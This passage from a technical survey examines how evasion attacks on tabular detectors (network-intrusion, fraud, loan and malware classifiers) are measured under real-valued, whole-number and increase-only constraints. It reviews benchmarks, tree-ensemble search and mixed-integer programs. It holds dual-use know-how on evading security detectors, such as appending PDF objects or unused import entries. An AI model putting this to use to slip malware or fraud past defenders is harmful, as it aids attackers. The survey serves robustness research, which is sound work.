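A real-valued evasion is most likely to have no valid alternative when the classifier errs only on impossible values, as when a tree ensemble labels rows benign if the packet count is strictly between 3 and 4. This is least likely when the attacker can change many columns and needs only a small change in the score. For example, a row with 3.4 packets may have a neighbour with 3 packets and slightly more padding that evades just as well.

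A real-valued test may also understate risk, because it can include many impossible rows and still exclude the change that is easiest for a real attacker. For example, switching a payment from Visa to Mastercard changes two one-hot columns by 1 each. A test with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 excludes that switch, although it allows an impossible row with 0.9 in the Visa column and 0.1 in the Mastercard column. Similarly, a test that limits padding to 1,000 bytes misses an attacker who can easily add 50,000.

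When containment holds, a real-valued test is still useful because it covers every smaller allowed set, including those with rules the tester has not thought of. The conclusion for the more restricted attacker depends on the test's result.

| Result of the real-valued test | What follows for an attacker with a smaller allowed set |
|---|---|
| Proof that no row in the set evades | They cannot evade either |
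| Worst-case risk of 30% | Their worst-case risk is at most 30% |
| Attack finds an evading row they could produce | They can evade with this input |
| Attack finds only rows they could not produce | Nothing about whether they can evade |
| Attack finds no evading row | Nothing certain, because the search may have missed one |

### Evidence from discarding invalid rows

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure the overstatement. They ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections. Up to 80.3% of the altered rows were invalid, and discarding the invalid rows reduced the measured severity of most attacks by between 52.49% and 99.84%. They conclude that tests which keep such rows may substantially overstate real-world vulnerability.

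These attacks often produced unusable rows, but the figures don't measure how often a usable one existed. The share of valid rows depended on how each attack searches. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, had the lowest rate of invalid rows. FGSM and PGD tend to alter every feature, so they had more chances to break a rule. When Grini and colleagues used a convolutional network instead, four of the attacks produced no valid rows. They suggest that more complex models are more resistant to constrained attacks, but none of these attacks searched for valid rows.

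Their filter also differs from the integer level because it does not require counts to be whole numbers. It rounds binary columns and checks that the protocol, service and connection flag are compatible, so the measured reduction comes mainly from rules about categories.

### Four protocols on financial data

Zeng and colleagues compared filtering with searches that follow the rules. They kept the datasets, trained models, attack budget and random seeds the same and changed only how the test handled constraints. The benchmark has four public datasets.

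| Dataset | Rows | Fraud or default | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, as most features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| LCLD, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

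The experiments used a tenth of each dataset, with a fifth of that kept for testing, so the LCLD test set has about 26,800 loans. The CCFD test set has only about ten frauds, which helps explain why the CCFD results varied so much between seeds.

The main attack was CAPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data, with ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Its target was a neural network with two hidden layers. The four protocols were:

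- A: attack without constraints and keep every altered row.
- B: run the same attack, then discard the rows that break a constraint.
- C1: repair the row after each step of the attack, a form of projection.
- C2: repair the row after each step and change only mutable features.

#### Measuring performance with PR-AUC

The main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, and recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags. If there are four frauds and a bank flags five payments, two of which are fraud, precision is 40% and recall is 50%. Lowering the score threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and the area under it is 1 for a detector that scores every fraud above every legitimate payment.

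Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a program that labels every Sparkov payment legitimate is right 99.4% of the time but catches no fraud. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives, which is 0.006 on Sparkov and 0.20 on LCLD.

PR-AUC also has a floor above zero. In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) considered the worst possible ranking, in which every legitimate row scores above every fraud. Even then, precision rises above zero once the detector starts to flag frauds. The area under the resulting curve is 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π, where π is the share of positives. This gives a floor of about 0.107 for LCLD, 0.018 for IEEE-CIS and 0.003 for Sparkov.

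#### Results for the neural network

The table gives the mean PR-AUC over three seeds. A lower figure means that the attack did more damage.

| Dataset | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | not run | not run |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

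Zeng and colleagues also counted valid flips, the altered rows that satisfied all the constraints and changed the model's predicted label. The count does not separate bad loans that the model now approves from good loans that it now rejects.

| Dataset | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

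The two measures can differ because PR-AUC depends on the ranking, while label flips depend on one threshold. On CCFD, the attack lowered PR-AUC without flipping any labels.

On Sparkov and IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained test (A) greatly overstated the damage that the C2 attack could do, though for different reasons. On Sparkov, most of the difference came from requiring valid categories, which raised PR-AUC from 0.005 under A to 0.440 under C1. On IEEE-CIS, that requirement raised PR-AUC only from 0.075 to 0.079, and freezing the features outside the attacker's control (C2) then raised it to 0.412. The attacker's loss of control may not explain all of this second increase, because freezing features also removed invalid rows. Fewer than half of the altered IEEE-CIS rows satisfied every constraint under C1, while all of them did under C2. But valid flips also fell from 93.7 to 4.3, so losing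 control of those features did hinder the attack.

The repair for categories may also have been too strict. It sets the largest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the rest to 0. If the one-hot columns kept their values of 0 and 1, as the description of the preprocessing suggests, a budget of 0.1 leaves the original category at 0.9 or above and every other category at 0.1 or below. The repair then always restores the original category, so the attack could never switch categories under C1 or C2. In that case, the higher scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov do not cover a fraudster who uses a different card.

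#### Why filtering found 3.7 valid flips and projection found thousands

Under the instalment formula in LCLD, a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500, the instalment must rise to $348.75. An unconstrained attack moves each column in whichever direction lowers the score, so it might reduce the instalment to $310. Such an attack is very unlikely to satisfy the formula by accident. Only about 0.1% of the altered rows were valid under A, and filtering left an average of 3.7 valid flips.

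The C1 attack can still change the amount, rate and term, but it recalculates the instalment after each step and computes the next gradient from the corrected row. This raised the number of valid flips to 2,071.0, and C2 raised it further to 2,832.3, about a tenth of the test set.

The second increase came from a rise in the share of flips that were valid, from 73.2% under C1 to 100% under C2. Dividing the valid flips by these shares gives about 2,830 total flips under each protocol, so the C2 attack flipped about as many labels even though it was allowed to change fewer features. Freezing features made every flip valid by stopping the attack from breaking other rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts.

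The attack almost completely reversed the model's ranking on LCLD under A, C1 and C2. PR-AUC was 0.105 in all three cases, which is essentially the lowest possible value for a dataset with 20% positives. The results therefore show no overstatement on this dataset, but PR-AUC could not have revealed one even if the unconstrained attack had been somewhat stronger. The budgets may also differ, because the repair follows the budget check. A recalculated instalment can therefore move by more than 0.1, and some rows reached under C1 and C2 may be outside the set tested under A.

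On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the PR-AUC under B equals the score without an attack, although almost no altered rows survived the filter. This would be expected if each discarded row were replaced by its original. A tester who saw only the 0.433 on IEEE-CIS might conclude that the model was robust, when the attack had produced almost no usable rows.

#### How the choice of protocol changed the ranking of models

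Zeng and colleagues also used Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, to compare the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. They ran the attack under protocols A and B.

| Dataset | Order under A, most robust first | Order under B, most robust first |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD | XGBoost, ensemble, neural network | XGBoost, ensemble, neural network |
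| IEEE-CIS | neural network, ensemble, XGBoost | XGBoost, ensemble, neural network |
| LCLD | XGBoost, ensemble, neural network | ensemble, XGBoost, neural network |
| Sparkov | XGBoost, ensemble, neural network | XGBoost, neural network, ensemble |

On IEEE-CIS, the order of the three models reversed completely. XGBoost had the lowest score under A (0.037) and the highest under B (0.548). On LCLD, the ensemble overtook XGBoost only narrowly, by 0.367 to 0.360.

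A bank that chose its model by one of these rankings could choose badly. The ranking under B mostly reflects how well each model does without an attack, at least for the neural network, whose scores under B are within 0.003 of its unattacked scores on the three constrained datasets. The benchmark does not rank all three models under C2, but the ensemble's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS under C2 is 0.030, far below the neural network's 0.412, although the ensemble ranked ahead under B.

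The protocol also affected which defences looked worthwhile. Under C2, training the neural network on attacked rows raised its PR-AUC on LCLD from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean left the PR-AUC at 0.105, which is unsurprising given that most changes are no larger than 0.1 standard deviations.

This benchmark's constraints cover categories, formulas, ranges and which features can change. They neither require counts to be whole numbers nor forbid decreases, so even the C2 attacker is real-valued in those respects. The results show that a realistic restriction can change the measured risk enormously or hardly at all, but they do not compare real-valued, integer and increase-only attackers.

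### HopSkipJump with and without constraints

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* includes a comparison that does involve whole numbers. The target was CatBoost, another boosted tree ensemble, which classified network flows by four features: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. The study ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 flows, with and without constraints. The constrained version ran the same search, then rounded the byte count and kept only the largest value in each group of categories. The study also ran A2PM, an attack for tabular data that bases its changes on patterns in the data.

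| Attack | Flows whose predicted label changed | Malicious flows that passed as benign in a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 81.8% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 84.5% |

The unconstrained test may have overstated the risk by less than the factor of about two that the two HopSkipJump rows suggest. The repair was applied only after the search had finished, and it moved some samples back across the decision boundary. HopSkipJump did not search again for replacements, so 42.9% and 48.3% are only lower bounds on what an attacker bound by these rules could achieve. A2PM changed more labels than even unconstrained HopSkipJump and let 84.5% of malicious flows pass, which supports this reading.

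The three attacks did not share a budget, so their figures don't cleanly measure how far real-valued changes overstate risk. The unconstrained rows were typically about 147 units from the originals on the study's combined distance scale, and the constrained HopSkipJump rows were about 4. The study also allowed changes to all four features, but changing a flow's protocol or connection state may stop the underlying attack from working.

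In the same study, a correction for overstatement went too far. The study's software gives less weight to successes that are invalid or too far from the original, which cut the unconstrained attack's rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The software then combines several such measures into a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 73 against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against the constrained attacks and A2PM. The same model looked much safer when tested with attacks that mostly produced unusable rows.

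An earlier experiment with the same software gave more reassuring results. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 100 flows with more features. Making the rows valid reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 76% to 5% against CatBoost and from 100% to 0% against a neural network. For the neural network, the repair applied only to categories, because the counts were already standardised and Silva did not round them. No other constrained attack succeeded much more than 9% of the time against CatBoost or 11% against the neural network. The real-valued tests may well have overstated the risk here, but the evidence covers only 100 flows and a few attacks, and A2PM was restricted to very small numerical changes on the neural network.

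### Random noise as a baseline

A high success rate can also mean that the model is sensitive to almost any change. To check this, Nassiri and colleagues compared their attack with random noise. For a budget ε, they drew the change to each feature at random between −ε and ε and clipped it to the same range as in the attack. They subtracted the share of rows the model misclassified under noise from the share it misclassified under attack. A large difference means the direction of the attack's changes mattered.

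| Dataset | Model | Largest reported gap, in percentage points | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 | 0.20 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 35.1 | 0.05 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 38.5 | 0.30 |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 54.3 | 0.30 |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 51.4 | 0.50 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 52.0 | 0.10 |

For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the gap between the error rates under attack and under random noise fell from 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05 to 0.6 at 0.50. At the larger budget, random noise caused errors almost as often as the attack did. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household and other connected devices, the same model's gap grew from 0.1 to 51.4 points over these budgets. XGBoost misclassified 64.7% of the attacked N-BaIoT rows at a budget of 0.50, but also 26.1% of the rows with random noise. Without the noise baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 64.7%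 to the attack's choice of changes.

The uniform-noise baseline slightly favours the attack, because the attack can make larger changes within the same budget. It can move every feature by the full ε, while the noise moves each by only ε/2 on average. With the 75 features of CIC-IDS2017, the L2 distance is up to about 8.7ε for the attack and about 5ε for the noise. Some of the gap may therefore come from the size of the change rather than its direction. Noise that moved every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random, would separate the two effects better.

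Noise also produces invalid rows, with fractional packet counts and inconsistent columns. A large gap shows that the search found a weakness in the model, but a real attacker may be unable to exploit it. Nassiri and colleagues warn that their largest budgets may be unrealistic for some network features. They recommend that future tests restrict which features can change and enforce their types, their ranges and the relations between columns.

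## Whole-number changes: rounding, tree models and exact search

Counts change only by whole numbers, so the smallest change an attacker can make to one is 1. With an L1 or L-infinity budget below 1, measured in raw counts, the attacker can't change any count. On a standardised scale, the smallest step is 1 divided by the column's standard deviation. In a column that records only presence or absence, as in many Android malware detectors, a single step covers the whole range.

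If the attacker can change only counts, the worst-case risk rises in jumps as the budget grows. With a raw budget of 0.9 they can change nothing, but with a budget of 1 they might evade with every row.

The restriction also makes the search harder. A gradient gives the direction in which the score falls fastest, but a step in that direction usually gives fractional values. An attacker who wants the best whole-number row has to choose among combinations of changes. If each count can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one, ten counts give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows and 42 counts give about 10²⁰.

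### Rounding a real-valued result

The simplest approach is to run a real-valued attack and round the result. This can fail in two ways, which the earlier detector illustrates. That detector flags a row when its score, a − 0.4b − 1.5, exceeds 0, and the smallest real-valued change that evades it lowers a until the score is exactly 0.

| Start (a, b) | After the attack | After rounding | Score after rounding | L1 change after rounding |
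|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (2.7, 3) | (3, 3) | 0.3 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | (2.3, 2) | (2, 2) | −0.3 | 1 |

From (3, 3), rounding restores the original row and undoes the attack. From (3, 2), the rounded row still evades, but rounding increases the change from 0.7 to 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.8. Rounding can also miss an evasion that the budget allows. With a budget of 1, the attacker could go from (3, 3) to (2, 3), which scores −0.7, but 2.7 rounds to 3 instead of 2.

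Rounding each value towards its starting point always respects the budget, because no change gets larger, but it weakens the attack. Rounding to the nearest whole number can increase each feature's change by up to half a unit. For example, five changes of 0.6 have an L1 size of 3 before rounding and 5 afterwards. Under a whole-number L-infinity budget, rounding to the nearest whole number stays within the budget, since a change of at most 4, for instance, cannot round to 5.

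Image researchers faced this problem first, because image files store each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini and Wagner attack, ignored the restriction during the search and rounded at the end. It describes the loss of quality as slight. When rounding made an attack fail, a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time repaired it in every case.

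Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) later reported less reassuring results in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. They ran 20 open-source attack tools on image classifiers and compared success before and after conversion to whole pixel values. The conversion reduced the success of 14 tools, in some cases from 100% to 10%. FGSM was the only attack for which a tester could avoid the problem entirely by adjusting the tool's settings. It moves every pixel by the same amount, so the tester can set that amount to a whole number of brightness levels. This would not work directly on a standardised table, where one packet and one byte are steps of different sizes.

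Bu and colleagues then searched directly over whole pixel values and succeeded close to 100% of the time. So much of the loss after rounding probably came from the search method, not from a shortage of images that evade the classifier. Tables may behave differently, because a column with values from 0 to 10 has much coarser steps than a pixel.

### Searching over whole numbers directly

Biggio and colleagues proposed a way to use gradients while keeping every row in whole numbers. At each step, the attacker considers the permitted neighbours of the current row, such as those that differ by one in a single count. The attacker computes one gradient and picks the neighbour whose change best matches the direction of descent, provided that it lowers the objective. This condition prevents a whole step from overshooting a minimum. Scoring every neighbour instead would take up to 200 evaluations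 per step for a PDF detector with 100 keywords.

Suppose the gradient for three keyword counts, /OpenAction, /Comment and /PageLayout, is (0.3, −0.5, −0.2). The score falls fastest when /Comment rises, so the attacker adds one comment, checks that the score has fallen, and computes the gradient again. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker keeps changing the most useful keyword count until that count reaches its limit. Under an L1 budget this gives the lowest score available, because every unit of change uses the same amount of the budget and has a fixed effect on the score.

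With other classifiers, the search can stop too early. If adding a packet or padding alone raises the score, but doing both lowers it, the search takes neither step. The method also needs a useful gradient, which tree models lack.

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, find the easiest evasion exactly by using a shortest-path search. Each possible row is a node in a graph, and each permitted change is an edge weighted by how hard it is for the attacker to make. The search finds the path with the lowest total weight from the original row to one that evades the classifier. Their example is a Twitter-bot detector that uses two counts. Four changes are possible at each step, so 30 steps give up to 4³⁰ paths, which would take 36 years to explore at one per nanosecond. But many paths lead to the same account, and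 only 1,861 distinct accounts lie within 30 steps. A search that skips accounts it has already checked can cover them almost instantly. With many features, the number of distinct rows becomes unmanageable.

Kulynych and colleagues use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to avoid checking most rows. It ranks each candidate by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and it provably finds the lowest-cost answer if the estimate is never too high. The real-valued evasion cost is such an estimate, because allowing real-valued changes as well as whole-number ones can't raise the minimum cost. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives this real-valued cost.

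They tested the method on 41 accounts that a logistic regression model had classified as bots. The model divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges, and one change moved a feature to the next range. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to evade the model. The true minimum cost was at most 26 times the real-valued estimate, or 486 times when the attacker had to make the model at least 75% confident that the account was human. The reported averages are about 4.4 for the true cost and 2.18 for the estimate, so the typical gap is probably nearer twofold, if both averages cover the same accounts. The gap comes from the encoding as well as from whole steps, because the model gives each range its own one-hot column and the real-valued attacker can set those columns to fractions.

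### Why one tree differs from many

Each leaf of a decision tree permits an interval of values for each feature. Training adds a split only if some training rows fall on each side, so every leaf contains at least one training row. If the training counts are whole, that row is a whole-number point in the leaf. An attacker limited to whole numbers can therefore reach every leaf that a real-valued attacker can, provided there is no limit on the size of the changes. The whole-number rule affects how large a change is needed to evade a single tree, but not whether evasion is possible.

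This remains true if some features are fixed or can only rise, because the intervals for different features are independent. For each feature, the attacker keeps the starting value if it is already in the interval and otherwise changes it to a whole number inside the interval. The argument may not hold if rules connect columns, such as a formula for a total.

How much further an integer attacker must move than a real-valued one depends on where the software places its thresholds and how it treats values equal to them. *The Conditioning Bias in Binary Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Timár and Kovács, 2023) notes that implementations commonly put a threshold midway between two observed values. If the training rows at a split have counts of 3 and 5, the threshold is 4. From a count of 3, a real-valued attacker crosses the test x ≤ 4 with a change slightly above 1, while an integer attacker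 has to reach 5, a change of 2. If the software tests x < 4 instead, the integer attacker needs a change of only 1, and the real-valued attacker's change is almost the same as before.

An ensemble adds the outputs of several trees, so the argument for a single tree no longer holds. Suppose a detector has one count feature, x, and flags a row when the sum of two trees' outputs is positive. Tree 1 gives +2 if x ≤ 4 and −1 otherwise. Tree 2 gives −1 if x ≤ 4.5 and +2 otherwise.

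| Value of x | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | +2 | −1 | +1 | malicious |
| above 4, up to 4.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | legitimate |
| above 4.5 | −1 | +2 | +1 | malicious |

Every whole number scores +1, but x = 4.2 scores −2. Each leaf contains whole numbers, but the overlap between the right-hand leaf of tree 1 and the left-hand leaf of tree 2 contains none. With an unlimited budget, the worst-case risk is 100% against the real-valued attacker and 0% against the integer attacker. Starting from x = 4, the real-valued attacker can succeed with any positive budget.

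Such thresholds can arise in ordinary training because a random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the rows. If the rows that reach a split include counts of 3 and 5 but not 4, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is 4. If they include 4 and 5, the midpoint between those counts is 4.5.

A tester can remove these gaps by rounding thresholds on count features down. For a whole number, x ≤ 4.5 is the same test as x ≤ 4, so the label of every whole-number row stays the same. In the example, both thresholds become 4, and x = 4.2 then scores +1. Every region in which the ensemble's score is constant now contains a row with whole counts, as every leaf of a single tree does. Unless other rules connect the columns, the real-valued attacker can then succeed with smaller changes than the integer attacker but has no additional regions to exploit.

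*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) uses the same regions to reduce an infinite set of altered rows to a finite one. The score cannot change between neighbouring thresholds, so a search needs only one candidate value from each interval. Even so, ten features with 20 thresholds each give 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion.

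There is probably no efficient search method that works for every tree ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding any row with a positive score is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general solution is known. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. They build one tree per clause and give a large negative output to the single path on which that clause fails, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. Since the proof needs only features with the values 0 and 1, requiring whole numbers does not make the general problem easier.

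### Exact search as a mixed-integer program

Particular ensembles may still be manageable. Kantchelian and colleagues express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can then find the smallest evading change or prove that none exists. The program has three kinds of variable:

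- A predicate variable p for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false.
- A leaf variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered row reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.
- A bound variable b for the largest change to any feature, needed only under L-infinity.

Constraints keep these variables consistent. If x ≤ 4 is true, x ≤ 4.5 must also be true, so the predicate variables for one feature satisfy p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … when their thresholds are in ascending order. The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1. If p is the predicate variable at the root, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to p and those on the "false" side add up to 1 − p. At a lower split, these sums are at most p and at most 1 − p, where p is that split's predicate variable, because the row may not reach the split. A final constraint multiplies each leaf variable by its leaf's output and requires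 the total to fall on the evading side of the classifier's threshold.

The two-tree detector gives a very small program. Let p be 1 if x ≤ 4, and q be 1 if x ≤ 4.5. Tree 1 then outputs 3p − 1 and tree 2 outputs 2 − 3q, so the total is 3p − 3q + 1. The ordering constraint p ≤ q leaves three possibilities. Only p = 0 with q = 1 gives a total of 0 or less, so the solver finds the interval between 4 and 4.5.

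The objective measures the distance from the starting row. From x = 3, the nearest points in the three intervals are at distances of 0, just over 1 and just over 1.5. The expression 1.5 − p − 0.5q gives these distances, apart from a tiny margin for crossing each threshold, so the solver can minimise the change using only linear terms. Kantchelian and colleagues build such an expression for each feature and add the expressions up. The same method works for L0, L1 and the square of L2. For L-infinity, the solver minimises a bound b, with every feature's distance constrained to be at most b.

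To require whole numbers, the tester adds the constraint p = q, because the two tests agree on every whole number. The total is then always 1, and the solver proves that no whole-number row evades. The distances also change, since the nearest whole number above 4.5 is 5, which is 2 from the start. Kantchelian and colleagues make the same simplification for features that are either 0 or 1, because all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equivalent for them. The program can also include other restrictions.

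| Restriction | Addition to the program |
|---|---|
| A feature cannot fall | Set p = 0 for every test x ≤ τ that is false at the start |
| A feature is fixed | Keep all its predicate variables at their starting values |
| Exactly one of K categories applies | Require p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1, where pᵢ = 1 if category i is absent |
| One column cannot exceed another | Add variables for the two values, link them to the tests, and require the inequality |
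| The change must stay within a budget | Limit the distance instead of minimising it |

With a fixed budget, the solver can find an evading row, prove that none exists or run out of time. The share of inputs for which it finds an evading row is a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and adding the share for which it runs out of time gives an upper bound.

Exact search can run out of time. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one boosted ensemble on attacked examples, and after a day the solver still had not found its smallest evasion. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, made repeated searches 7.7 times faster on average by using the fact that successful attacks on one ensemble tend to alter the same few features. They fix the other features, remove the branches that can no longer be reached, and search the smaller ensemble first. If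 they find no attack, they search the full ensemble, because an attack might still exist that changes the fixed features. If a real attacker cannot change those features anyway, a proof that the smaller ensemble has no evasion also holds for the full one.

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare seven kinds of model that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures. The test allowed any real pixel value between 0 and 1, so an ordinary image file may not be able to store some of the smallest evasions exactly.

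### Exact search on network flows

Tree ensembles did much better in Zaro's study of a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network flows. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, but not the server's responses or the TCP flags. Counts had to stay whole numbers, and each mean had to stay between its minimum and maximum. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of benign flows.

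The budget applies to standardised logarithms, so it limits the factor by which 1 + x can change. For the median feature, this factor is 1.18 at a budget of 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. The table shows what these factors allow for two example counts.

| Budget | Whole numbers reachable from 3 packets | Whole numbers reachable from 600 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 only | 509 to 708 |
| 0.2 | 2 to 6 | 316 to 1,140 |
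| 0.5 | 0 to 19 | 120 to 3,004 |

At the smallest budget, only the byte count can change.

One of Zaro's attacks, based on a method called SimBA, visits the features in random order, tries the largest permitted increase and decrease, and keeps a change if it lowers the score. This can miss a narrow range of values that evade the classifier. For example, if the budget allows 2 to 6 packets and only a count of 5 evades, the attack tries 2 and 6 and misses it. A second search, used only on the tree ensembles, therefore tries values just below and above the trees' thresholds, up to 24 per flow and feature. Both searches change one feature at a time, so Zaro also solved the mixed-integer program, which considers all the changes together.

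The table gives the percentage of malicious flows that each detector still caught. For the exact search, the lower figure includes only flows with a proof that no evasion exists, and the upper figure also includes unresolved flows as caught.

| Detector and search | Budget 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SimBA | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Random forest, thresholds | not run | not run | 99.7 | 99.3 |
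| Random forest, exact | not run | not run | 99.8 to 99.9 | 98.8 to 99.3 |
| XGBoost, SimBA | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| XGBoost, thresholds | not run | not run | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| XGBoost, exact | not run | not run | 100.0 | 99.3 to 99.7 |
| Convolutional network, SimBA | 99.7 | 99.3 | 90.9 | 18.7 |
| FT-Transformer, SimBA | 99.7 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 66.7 |

The exact search covered up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five runs. In roughly 20,000 searches across both budgets and both tree ensembles, it found 55 evasions and left 49 flows unresolved. The trees' high scores within this allowed set are therefore not due to weak search. The neural networks have no such guarantee, and a better attack could lower their detection rates further.

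In the table, the simpler searches evaded XGBoost with 0.2% to 0.3% of flows at a budget of 0.2, although the exact search certified essentially all of them. This would be impossible with the same inputs and allowed set, so the tests must have differed. They may have used different flows or counted flows that XGBoost missed before any attack. Rounding may also have moved some values outside the permitted range. At a budget of 0.05, for example, 3 packets can become at most 3.72, which rounds to 4. The difference is too small to affect the overall result.

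Zaro had not expected the trees to hold up so well and suggests, without testing it, that many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, such as server responses and flags. Counting those splits would be a first check, and repeating the exact search with the attacker allowed to change those features would be a stronger one. It is also unknown how much the whole-number rule contributes, because measuring that would require running the same search without it.

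### When a stronger attack appears weaker

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* also keeps packet and byte counts whole, but its XGBoost detector was much easier to evade. The attack moves each malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow and can change 23 of 29 features. The study compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that reads each flow as text, on 15,000 altered malicious flows and 15,000 unaltered benign flows from UNSW-NB15.

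The study reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detection rates below follow from the F1 scores and the false-positive rates, which stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa.

| Distance moved towards the benign average | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost detection | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.994 | 99.6% |
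| 5% | 0.972 | 95% | 0.970 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.970 | 95% | 0.980 | 97% |
| 15% | 0.692 | 53% | 0.955 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.619 | 45% | 0.968 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.741 | 59% | 0.955 | 92% |
| 40% | 0.820 | 70% | 0.888 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.772 | 63% | 0.945 | 90% |
| 70% | 0.655 | 49% | 0.925 | 87% |

XGBoost's detection rate fell to 45% when flows moved 20% of the way, but rose back to 70% at 40%. It rose because the attack tries only one altered version of each flow at each strength. An attacker allowed to move flows up to 40% of the way could still use the 20% versions, so XGBoost would catch at most 45% of flows.

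The study suggests that XGBoost's uneven results come from flows crossing different trees' thresholds as their feature values change, but it did not test this. The two-tree example shows how this could happen, because its score falls and then rises again as x increases. The same pattern can occur with whole-number counts, because an interval of evading values can contain whole numbers and have flagged values on both sides.

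Both studies keep counts as whole numbers, yet XGBoost caught over 99% of attacked flows in one and less than half in the other. This difference is consistent with Zaro's explanation, because the attacker in the three-axis study can change a much larger share of the features. But the datasets, attacks and sizes of the changes also differ, so the comparison cannot confirm it.

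## Increase-only changes: where the restriction comes from and where it fails

The increase-only rule suits file formats that tolerate extra content. An attacker can easily add content to such a file, but removing what is already there may stop the attack from working.

PDF files are the standard example. A PDF is a set of linked objects, and editing software can save a new version by appending objects to the old file. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this mechanism to insert objects, along with their keywords, but can hardly remove an embedded object without corrupting the file. Similarly, a Windows program lists the operating-system functions it imports, which can include functions it never calls. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, note that anyone can add entries to this list without touching the program's code. Deleting an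 entry that the code calls would break the program. For Android malware, *REPLICANT* (2026) describes attackers who copy self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps. If the detector records each component as present (1) or absent (0), the copied code can only turn zeros into ones.

Another reason for the rule in network traffic is that a host can always send another packet but can't take back one it has already sent. In *AdIoTack*, Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili rely on this when they attack a detector that totals each device's traffic every minute. Once the detector has counted a packet, the attacker can't remove it from that minute's total, even if the attack didn't need it.

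### The PDF experiment of 2013

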